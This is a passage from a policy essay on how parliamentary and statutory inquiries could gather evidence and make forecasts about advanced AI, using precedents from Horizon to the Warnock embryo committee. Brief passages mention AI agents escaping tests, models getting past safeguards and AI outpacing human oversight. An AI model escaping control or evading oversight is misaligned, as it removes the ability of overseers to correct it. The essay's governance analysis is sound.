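In practice, a British inquiry cannot use these powers on people abroad. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer, lived in Australia. She gave the Horizon inquiry a written statement but refused in 2024 to give oral evidence, and the inquiry had to do without it. An AI inquiry would often have this problem, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. The chair could compel managers at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to give evidence. But a British employee of OpenAI or Anthropic cannot hand over files that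 only colleagues in California control.

A select committee's power to send for people and papers is much weaker. The House of Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. In April 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to appear before a committee, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

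Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, turned down repeated requests to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. That November the committee learned that the founder of Six4Three, a software company that was suing Facebook, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee ordered him to hand them over, an official escorted him to Parliament, and the MPs published some of the documents. No inquiry could plan on such luck, but the case shows that a committee's power to demand documents has some force when the person holding them is in Britain.

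Witnesses before a committee also get some protection, because British courts cannot use their evidence against them. An American court might, so a former employee in San Francisco who has signed a confidentiality agreement may risk more by testifying than one in London.

### New York's task force on automated decisions

A body can also fail to get evidence from the government that created it. In December 2017 New York's city council passed a law on the software that city agencies use to make or help make decisions, such as which school a child attends. The bill originally required agencies to publish their source code. The final version, Local Law 49 of 2018, instead set up an Automated Decision Systems Task Force of officials, academics and campaigners.

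The members had to recommend which systems new rules should cover and how the city should tell people about them. They also had to work out how someone could get an explanation of a decision, how the city could find out whether a system was biased, and what it should do for the people harmed. But the law gave them no power to demand information, and it protected proprietary material and police operations from disclosure.

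In April 2019, almost a year after Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force, two of its members complained to the council. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Solon Barocas, an information scientist at Cornell, said that despite repeated requests the city had not identified a single system to them. The members could hardly design a way to explain decisions without knowing how the city made any of them.

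The official report, published that November, did not list the systems in use. It recommended building up expertise in the agencies, widening public discussion and giving somebody formal responsibility for managing the systems. De Blasio immediately created a post for this last role. In December the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker had sat on the task force, published a shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes*. Edited by Rashida Richardson, it described how the official process had gone wrong and made the more detailed recommendations that its contributors thought the city needed.

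The city could have listed the algorithmic tools its agencies used. A 2022 local law requires agencies to report on these tools every year, and they have done so. The difficulty in 2019 was therefore mainly that nobody was required to give the task force information. A government that sets up an AI inquiry can avoid this problem if the founding document orders departments to give members a list of relevant systems and incidents before the first meeting.

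### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights can require documents, but its inquiry into AI relied mainly on invited witnesses and an open call for evidence, which closed in September 2025. Some of its best evidence came from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. On 25 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which British regulators could block an AI system that had serious risks built into it. According to the committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the main example he could think of was a law that sets conditions for automated decisions. He said that in most other areas, regulators check after release whether a company has obeyed the law.

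Chakrabarti suggested that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one it has for medicines. Narayan did not claim it had one, and pointed to AISI's pre-release tests. Once the minister had said all this in public, the committee no longer had to prove it to the government, although a lawyer could have worked it out from the statutes.

The companies were less helpful. When committee members asked whether the government's plan for AI struck the right balance between innovation and human rights, Microsoft's witness called it "a sensible start". Rob Sherman of Meta called the British strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Both companies gain from good relations with the British government, and the committee learned nothing about their models from this praise.

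Independent experts said more, but some of their claims needed checking. In January Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on AI ethics, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that most foundation models have "up to 60% hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. She did not name a test, and the rate depends heavily on the questions asked. A committee with its own technical staff could have found out where the number came from before relying on it.

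At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in December 2025, Sir Desmond Swayne asked two professors to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy answered eleven. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, chose four or five but urged members not to let his answer discourage them from "listening to the 11s". Members learned that two well-informed people disagreed, but to find out why, they would have had to ask each man which of the other's assumptions he rejected.

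In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its evidence supports both recommendations fairly well, because ministers and regulators can describe gaps in the law from their own work. But it would have been a weak basis for any finding about superintelligence.

### The business committee's hearing

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 22 September, inviting them to testify. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists some possible questions, such as whether the law should require safety tests before release and whether firms would accept a duty to report serious incidents.

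The hearing on 13 October had three parts. Former laboratory staff went first, so that the MPs could immediately put their evidence to the companies, which came second. AISI and senior civil servants came last. The order was clever, but the timetable in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) gave the four companies only an hour between them, about 15 minutes each. The companies sent policy specialists, who were unlikely to know the details of unreleased research. Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, sits in the House of Lords, so a Commons committee could not have forced him to come.

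One of the former employees was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result, and OpenAI later dropped the condition. His case shows how a contract can keep evidence from an inquiry even if nobody defies a summons. The former employees told MPs that commercial pressure, contracts and the fear of losing money discourage staff from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They are good witnesses on this subject but less useful on the newest models, because someone who left in 2024 has not worked on those of 2026.

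The companies disagreed about binding rules. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) recounts that Booth-Smith wanted them and that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some, beginning with incident reports. When a member directly asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind whether he supported a binding legal framework, he answered that his company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman did not endorse a binding framework either, and welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular industries.

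Duff Gordon also explained why OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. He said that it "didn't refuse enough" and that its alignment (how well it does what people intend) had not progressed enough. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that he offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision two weeks earlier, so the MPs gained little beyond an official explanation. To assess that explanation, they would have needed the test results and the score at which OpenAI would have released the model.

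The companies were more specific about what they would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies brought them evidence that a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. This promise is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI could stop training or releasing a model it controlled, but that it does not always control models that other companies host. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* pointed out that the developers therefore have no "safety switch" that works in every case. This limit was probably the most useful thing the companies told MPs, who could write it into a law.

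The officials were the most candid witnesses. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that he could not stop a company from releasing a model he thought was dangerous, and said that AISI does not certify models. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now, according to Infobae. None of this was secret. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne mentioned the officials' admission that the government had not decided how or when it would act, which struck him more.

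The hearing mostly produced opinions about regulation because most of the questions the MPs had announced asked for them. Byrne told Wired that he had wanted to expose the differences between the companies and show that nobody could rely on them to regulate themselves. He did expose the differences. But an inquiry into recursive self-improvement would need to ask for facts, such as how much of a company's research AI systems did last month, how the company measures that, and how many times this year a model has got past its safeguards. A company could still refuse to answer, but it would find it harder to reply with a general statement about standards.

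The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. The report identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models. The MPs asked for a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training or block a release. They have kept the inquiry open so they can return to questions the witnesses did not answer. Keeping it open may be the best tool available to a committee that cannot punish anyone, because companies that expect to appear again have a reason to be accurate.

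### Whether an inquiry could rely on AISI

Companies already show AISI things they would not show MPs. AISI tests some models before release, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. An inquiry with few technical staff would want to use its results.

But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that AISI's voluntary access to models has been under threat. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to at a summit the previous November. Rowe's *MPs on AI* adds that the committee wanted the next government to name these developers. A year later, an MP asked whether ministers would discuss with Google its compliance with a later set of voluntary commitments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025),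 the answer was that ministers expected all the signatories to stand by their agreements.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much access has improved. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to UK Parliament. Companies may insist on this discretion, but it is a serious problem for an inquiry. If AISI had raised no concern about a model, the inquiry's members would not know whether the model had passed AISI's tests or AISI had never had access to it.

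A statutory inquiry could order AISI to hand over its results, just as the Covid-19 inquiry obtained the prime minister's messages. AISI's files are in Britain, so the inquiry would avoid the difficulty of reaching companies in California. But companies might then show AISI less in future. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as already "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. The chair could promise to keep the results confidential, but a company that could withdraw at any time might not take the risk. A legal right of access would solve this, as the business committee argues. An Australian parliamentary committee would go further and place evaluators inside the laboratories.

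Members would also have to find out where AISI's evidence comes from. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the letter Burnham read to MPs said companies were using AI to build their next models. It said there was evidence that this development was accelerating, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". If AISI measured this itself, the letter is strong independent support for what Dario Amodei has said about self-improvement. If AISI was mainly repeating what Anthropic and its competitors had reported, the letter adds very little. Burnham had also questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis about their companies' research that weekend, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A prime minister can get frank answers in a private call, but an inquiry would have to ask the questions again in a setting where somebody could check the answers.

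### Secrecy inside the inquiry

The public may also want evidence from the inquiry itself. Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI held its early meetings in private. The privacy group EPIC asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019.

The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to follow the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that it was an agency. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, which must normally open its meetings to the public. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission could be both. The commission held its first public meeting the following month, by video.

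By then the commission had begun to release records. One was a May 2019 presentation on China's technology industry, which described state surveillance as one of the first and best customers for AI. Readers could see how the commission was thinking about China almost two years before its final report, while there was still time to object.

There was a reasonable argument for secrecy, because the commissioners discussed classified information, and executives and officials may speak more honestly in private. An AI inquiry would have a further reason, since a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped from a test could help somebody repeat it. But the law on advisory committees already allows them to close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information and trade secrets. The commission had to justify each closure rather than meet in private by default, and it still delivered its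 final report in March 2021.

The Warner and Rounds bill would exempt its commission entirely from both laws that EPIC used. That looks unnecessary, because the commission could subpoena nervous companies and hear their secrets in closed session. A narrower exemption for trade secrets and security weaknesses would protect the companies almost as well, and would still let the public see whom the commissioners had met and what they had asked.

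## Judging whether and when a technology will arrive

The main job of a committee on the Singularity would be to decide what its evidence shows about the future. Official bodies have already made such judgments about other technologies, and three of them reported long enough ago for anyone to check whether they were right.

### The Lighthill report on AI

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, was getting more and more grant applications in artificial intelligence. Its specialist committees had views on individual projects, but its chairman wanted an outsider to look at the whole field. He chose Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids and jet noise. Lighthill promised only to describe how the subject looked to a lay person after two months of reading and consulting researchers. The council published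 his report in 1973.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for a particular practical job, such as reading printed characters. Category C was using computers to study the brain. Category B was building robots, including programs that imitated human abilities such as playing games or making sense of a scene. It was supposed to be a bridge between the other two.

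He thought that researchers in A and C had achieved less than they had promised but had sensible aims. He was much harsher about B, mainly because of the "combinatorial explosion". When a program plans by trying out sequences of actions, the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the size of the problem. With ten choices at each step, there are a hundred two-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans. Programs could therefore cope with a few toy blocks on a table but failed in an ordinary room. A programmer could shorten the search by telling the program a lot about one kind of problem, but the program would then no longer be general-purpose.

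Some respected scientists had written to Lighthill that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not believe them. He expected that over the next 25 years research on advanced automation would merge into engineering, and computer modelling of the nervous system into the study of the brain, with little left between them.

That summer, the BBC broadcast a debate on the claim that "the general purpose robot is a mirage". Lighthill defended the claim against Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the American computer scientist John McCarthy. In a review of the report, McCarthy objected that its three categories left out what he considered the main subject, the study of problem-solving itself, whether by a brain or a machine.

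Lighthill was right about the period he covered, since no machine had general intelligence by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Lighthill was wrong about the longer run. Researchers later built programs that learn from examples which possibilities are worth considering, so programmers do not have to supply that knowledge. The same kind of neural network now translates, writes software and interprets pictures, and the field he expected to split has come together. He explained well why earlier programs failed, but he was too quick to assume that the same problem would limit later ones.

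The council cut its support after the report, and AI research survived at only a few British universities until the government started the Alvey programme for computing in 1983. It is hard to know how much of this Lighthill caused. The historian Jon Agar has shown that the council had already steered him, so the report was less independent than it looked. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to favour a category defined by its lack of a practical purpose. The council printed comments from several scientists, including Michie, alongside the report, but by then Lighthill had reached his verdict. A second member who disagreed could have made him defend the categories before he relied on them.

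### The American commission on automation

Many Americans in the early 1960s feared that computers and automatic machinery would put millions of people out of work. Unemployment had averaged more than 5% in every year since 1958. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress and asked it, among other things, how technology would affect jobs over the next ten years. The economist Howard Bowen chaired the commission, whose 14 members included Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union; Thomas Watson Jr., head of IBM; and Robert Solow, an economist who studied growth.

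The commissioners ordered studies of particular industries and examined productivity. If machines were about to replace workers on a huge scale, output per hour of work should have been rising very fast. It had grown by about 3.2% a year since the war, compared with about 2% in the previous decades, and farming accounted for much of the difference. In February 1966 the commission concluded that technological change had sped up but that there had been no "sharp break", and that one was unlikely in the next decade. It argued that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Machines would cost particular people their jobs, but the total number of jobs depended mainly on how much people, firms and the government spent, which the government could influence.

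The commission had answered its question correctly. Unemployment fell to 3.5% by 1969, helped by spending on the Vietnam War. It reached 9% in 1975, but that followed a jump in oil prices, and productivity was by then growing more slowly, when mass automation would have made it grow faster.

Its members gave their forecast an end date and looked for a sign that would have shown them to be wrong, and both practices are worth copying. But a sharp break shows up in productivity figures only after it has begun. That delay was acceptable for automation, because firms take years to replace their machinery. If AI systems started to speed up their own development, an inquiry that waited for the trend to show in annual statistics might be too late.

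The commission's members were also under pressure to agree. Reuther and two other union leaders signed the report but added that it lacked urgency. Getting them and the head of IBM to endorse one text was impressive, but a reader can't tell from it whether Reuther thought mass unemployment had a 5% chance or a 30% chance. A 30% chance would have given Congress good reason to prepare.

### Nanotechnology and "grey goo"

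In 2003 a British inquiry began to consider self-replicating machines, an idea close to the Singularity. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described how tiny machines might one day build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if they escaped and kept copying themselves, they could consume the living world, an outcome people called "grey goo". After newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine its benefits and risks and whether it needed new regulation.

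Ann Dowling, an engineering professor at Cambridge, chaired the working group. Its members were mostly scientists and engineers, but included the philosopher Onora O'Neill and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt. The group took evidence, held workshops and commissioned an opinion poll, in which 29% of people said they had heard of nanotechnology.

The July 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering dealt with grey goo, the idea of self-replicating nanoscale machines running out of control, mainly in an annex. The group found no evidence in peer-reviewed research that such machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in developing them. The report gave far more space to manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products such as sunscreens. It recommended that regulators treat these particles as new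 substances, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more about their effects.

This was good advice. Nobody has built a self-replicating machine of the kind Drexler described, but regulators have repeatedly had to deal with nanoparticles. Since 2013, for example, the European Union has required cosmetics labels to name them.

An AI inquiry could not safely reason the same way. The lack of interest was strong evidence in 2004 because nobody was likely to build such a machine by accident. Today, several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to automate AI research. The lack of published evidence is also less reassuring for AI than it was for nanotechnology, because companies do much of the leading research and keep many of their results secret.

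All three bodies were asked about a dramatic change and answered that it would not come soon. A committee that always gave this answer, without reading any evidence, would have done as well. Their success therefore does not show that an official body can recognise a dramatic change when one is coming.

### What Parliament expected in 2016 and 2018

The two parliamentary reports on AI are a better test of that, because AI changed so much soon after they came out. The Commons committee that called for a standing commission in 2016 described the AI of the time as "narrow and specific". In 2018 the Lords committee wrote that popular culture's portrayal of AI was very far from the "often more complex and mundane reality". Both descriptions were accurate, but neither committee estimated when machines might surpass people or how likely that was. Both concentrated on more immediate problems such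 as jobs, bias and the use of personal data.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than five years after the Lords reported. By August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic defines this as Claude being able to do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

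Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the committees have not been proved wrong about it. But they mistakenly treated a description of the systems existing at the time as a forecast. A minister who read either report would have had little reason to expect that, within ten years, AI systems would be able to write software, discuss law and help with research.

Better evidence was available from a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the answers implied a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Machines did not reach that point within nine years, and the researchers' answers varied widely with the wording of the question. Still, a minister who saw those figures would have known that specialists took an early arrival seriously, though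 most did not expect it.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI after their summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations advises them. The experts control the content and do not recommend particular policies.

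The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, calls the path of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain". It says that by 2030 progress could stop near its present level, slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. Companies' large investments suggest that they expect further gains, but unforeseen technical limits could prevent them. The report adds that tests cannot reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be outside the laboratory, and that even developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

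This forecast avoids the mistake of 2016 and 2018, since nobody could read it as a promise that AI will stay as it is. But its four possibilities cover almost everything that could happen by 2030, and a minister deciding how much to spend on preparations needs to know which are more likely.

Policymakers can test policies against a list of possible outcomes. A British government paper of 2023, *Future risks of frontier AI annex A*, describes five scenarios for 2030, which differ in such things as what AI can do, who has access to it and how the public feels about it. Policymakers can look for measures that would help in most of the five. A duty to report serious incidents would probably pass this test, because it would be a small burden if progress stalled and would help a great deal if progress accelerated. A ban on training more powerful models would be much harder to judge without some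 idea of how likely each scenario is.

The 2023 paper also shows how careful wording can hide a disagreement. It concludes that there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts consider one highly unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in ten could both accept that conclusion. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for peers, similarly says that the likelihood and severity of a loss of control are uncertain.

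The first edition of the international report, in January 2025, handled this better. It distinguished three groups of experts: those who thought a loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. It would have been more useful if it had also given the size of each group and the evidence that might change its members' minds.

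A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Bengio's group published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because a year was too long to wait. This problem would be much worse for an inquiry that took two years to write one report.

The UN General Assembly created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They must produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may not deal with military uses. More countries help choose the experts, which should make the panel's findings harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few rich states. But a wider range of views will also make it harder to agree on anything precise, and the military exclusion keeps the panel from considering some of the reasons governments might have for racing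 to build superintelligence.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's two directors gave a more worrying forecast, that AI could outpace human oversight, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about it. Burnham read this warning to MPs from de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

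The second statement is easier to defend, because it describes the state of the evidence and AISI spends much of its time testing safeguards. The first is a forecast, and the directors hedge it twice by saying they are uncertain whether something *could* happen. They might mean a chance of 5% or 60%, and they give no date by which the forecast could be checked.

According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, the letter is based on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Anthropic's data include the 26% figure, up from less than 1% in February, although the company has not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely on its own. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledge that many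 of the figures are the developers' own estimates, so an inquiry should not count the letter and the companies' statements as two independent sources.

These figures also measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If AI systems could do 90% of a research project instantly, but people needed as long as before for the rest, the project would be at most ten times faster. Inc. Russia reports that the letter names several such bottlenecks, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

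METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to estimate the speed of progress directly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes its November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate, and that help from AI explained about 80% of the acceleration. This is closer to what an inquiry would need, but METR stressed that the 80% was very uncertain. The estimate may be right, but outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Salvaggio points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

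Even a real doubling of speed would not show that a runaway process had started. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. At its current strength, roughly speaking, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of only 1% or 2%, then a smaller one, until the effect died away. AI would keep improving quickly, but people and new computer chips would still be driving it. Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, made this estimate before METR's report. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

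His argument is the most useful reply to AISI's warning because it identifies a quantity that both sides could try to measure. But it does not fully answer the warning, because AISI's directors are worried that oversight may fail, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. If AI systems write more code than people can read, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and an error they miss could affect the next generation of models.

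The forecast lost some of the directors' caution as others repeated it. The Associated Press report changed the AI Security Institute's "highly uncertain" to "not certain", which suggests much more confidence. Burnham quoted the directors accurately but then spoke of a tipping point. On the day the government published the letter, the institute also published an introduction to the subject. Its *Technical primer* explains that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up, but few people who heard the prime minister's warning will have read it.

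Some policies would reduce the need for a forecast. Dario Amodei has asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times. If an acceleration might show up in the data only a few months before it became dangerous, a compulsory wait would give evaluators time to notice it. But somebody would still have to judge whether the danger justified the delay.

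### Giving probabilities, with reasons

An inquiry could avoid much of this vagueness by giving its forecasts as probabilities. Members might put the chance of a particular event by the end of 2028 at between 15% and 35%, rather than writing that AI could outpace oversight. They would also list the evidence that raised or lowered the estimate and the findings that would change it. People could later compare the estimates with what happened, which they can't do with a word like "could". A single forecast proves little, since an event with a 20% chance will sometimes occur. But a body that made 50 short-term forecasts about AI would soon have a record that people could use to judge whether to trust its longer-term ones.

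The usual objection to giving policymakers numerical probabilities is that they misread them. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, intelligence officers gave President Obama probabilities ranging from under 50% to 95% that bin Laden was in the compound. Obama concluded that the odds were about even, and later complained that the numbers had "disguised uncertainty". His complaint had merit, because a figure of 70% can look like a measurement when it is one person's impression, and a president can't tell from a list of conflicting figures which officer has the best reasons.

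Words cause the same trouble, though, and it is harder to notice. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When a State Department official asked what that meant, Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, said he thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, and found that their odds ranged from 20% to 80%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate change reports took "very likely", which the scientists defined as a chance above 90%, to mean considerably less. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words.

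Members could make it harder for ministers to dismiss a 10% chance of losing control of AI by comparing it with risks the government already prepares for. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, puts the chance of a pandemic at between 5% and 25% over five years. But a figure for AI would depend much more on the judgement of the people who chose it, because there have been many pandemics to learn from and no cases of losing control of a superintelligence.

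The members' signed statements should include each person's own estimate, because an average can hide disagreement. If ten members report an average of 10%, they may all think the risk is about 10%, or nine may think there is no risk while the tenth is certain of disaster. In the second case, the minister should ask the tenth member why.

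## Setting a legal limit in advance: the Warnock committee on embryo research

Members of an inquiry who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree on a limit. In 2026, peers cited as an example the 14-day limit on embryo research, which a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed in 1984 and Parliament made law in 1990. The committee never settled when human life begins, and it misjudged some of the science, but British researchers still work within its limit.

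### How the committee worked

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. The technique helped infertile couples, but it also left scientists with living human embryos in the laboratory, which British law did not protect. Lord Glenarthur, a health minister, recalled "some disquiet about where this new technology might lead" (Hansard, 1984).

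Ministers appointed the committee in July 1982 to consider "recent and potential developments" in human fertilisation and embryology, including the social, ethical and legal implications, and to recommend policies and safeguards. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) explains that the members took abortion and contraception to be outside these terms. Otherwise they could recommend anything from a total ban to no regulation at all. They read "potential" cautiously and decided to respond only to what they knew and could realistically foresee.

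Warnock had 15 colleagues. Six were doctors, and another member, Anne McLaren, ran a research unit on mammalian development. The other eight were three people who worked in law, two social workers, a professor of theology, the chair of a Welsh health authority and the director of a charitable trust. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, whose work had led to Louise Brown's birth, were not members. The committee therefore had enough expertise to question the leading scientists without giving them a vote.

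*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) reports that nearly 300 organisations and specialists submitted evidence to the committee, 21 of them in person, and that the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. The government never published any of this evidence. When Hammond-Browning went back to the House of Commons Library in 2014, most of the organisations' submissions were missing. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the committee also did not explain how the evidence had influenced its recommendations. An AI inquiry should preserve and publish its evidence and explain how it used it, because people who lost the argument would want to check that somebody had read their submissions.

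The committee's members noticed that people who disagreed about almost everything else still wanted some limit, "some barriers that are not to be crossed". They also saw that the question of when life begins sounds factual but is partly a moral one that no experiment can answer. So they asked how people ought to treat a human embryo. They concluded that the law should give it some protection, but less than it gives a child or an adult, and a majority supported allowing research under licence.

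Eight of the 16 members signed at least one of the three formal dissents. Wendy Greengross, a family doctor, and David Davies wanted to let non-profit agencies arrange surrogate pregnancies under licence, while their colleagues wanted to make all such agencies illegal. Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker opposed all experiments on embryos, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Greengross and three others accepted research on embryos left over from IVF treatment, but not the creation of embryos for research, on which the committee had split nine to seven.

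Even so, all 16 members wanted a statutory body to license work on embryos, and the committee called this by far its most urgent recommendation. A committee on superintelligence might similarly disagree about whether anyone should ever build it, but agree that nobody should try without a licence.

### Why the limit was 14 days

Embryologists can date each stage of an embryo's development, but the committee accepted that no stage was an obvious biological limit for research, because development is continuous and each stage depends on the one before. People who gave evidence suggested several limits.

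| Days after fertilisation | What happens | Who favoured a limit there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The embryo starts to implant in the womb | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
| 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear | The British Medical Association, and then the committee |
| 17 | Early development of the nervous system begins | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
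| 22 to 23 | The tube that becomes the spinal cord starts to close | Some of those who thought only pain mattered |

The primitive streak is a thickening of cells that usually appears on about the fifteenth day. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so the committee treated the streak as the start of an individual's development. McLaren's advice largely shaped this scientific argument, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*. The argument is a fair but not decisive reason for choosing a point near day 14. A flatworm is one animal even though it can be cut into two living ones, and an embryo that could become twins might likewise already be an individual.

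The reasons for using a number of days, rather than a principle, are mostly practical. The obvious principle was to stop before an embryo could feel pain, but a limit based on that would have shifted with each new finding, because nobody knew when it was. To check a 14-day limit, an inspector needs only the date of fertilisation and a record of any time the embryo spent in a freezer, which does not count towards the 14 days. The committee wanted to make it a crime to exceed the limit, and a criminal law has to be clear. It also believed that only a precise rule would calm the public.

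The committee's approach was only partly utilitarian, though Hammond-Browning describes it that way. The majority weighed the benefits of research, such as better treatment for infertility, against the embryo's claim to protection. But a strict utilitarian would have allowed experiments until an embryo might feel pain, at least several days after the committee's limit. The members also wrote that even a complete calculation of harms and benefits could not settle whether the research was right.

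The 14-day limit predated the Warnock committee. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare cautiously supported embryo research, on condition that nobody kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, this seemed more than enough time. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* records that another federal panel supported the limit in 1994. But Congress never made it law, and from 1996 it refused to fund research that destroys embryos, which left private laboratories with no federal limit. Britain, by contrast, put the limit in a statute and made someone responsible for enforcing it.

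### From the report to the 1990 Act

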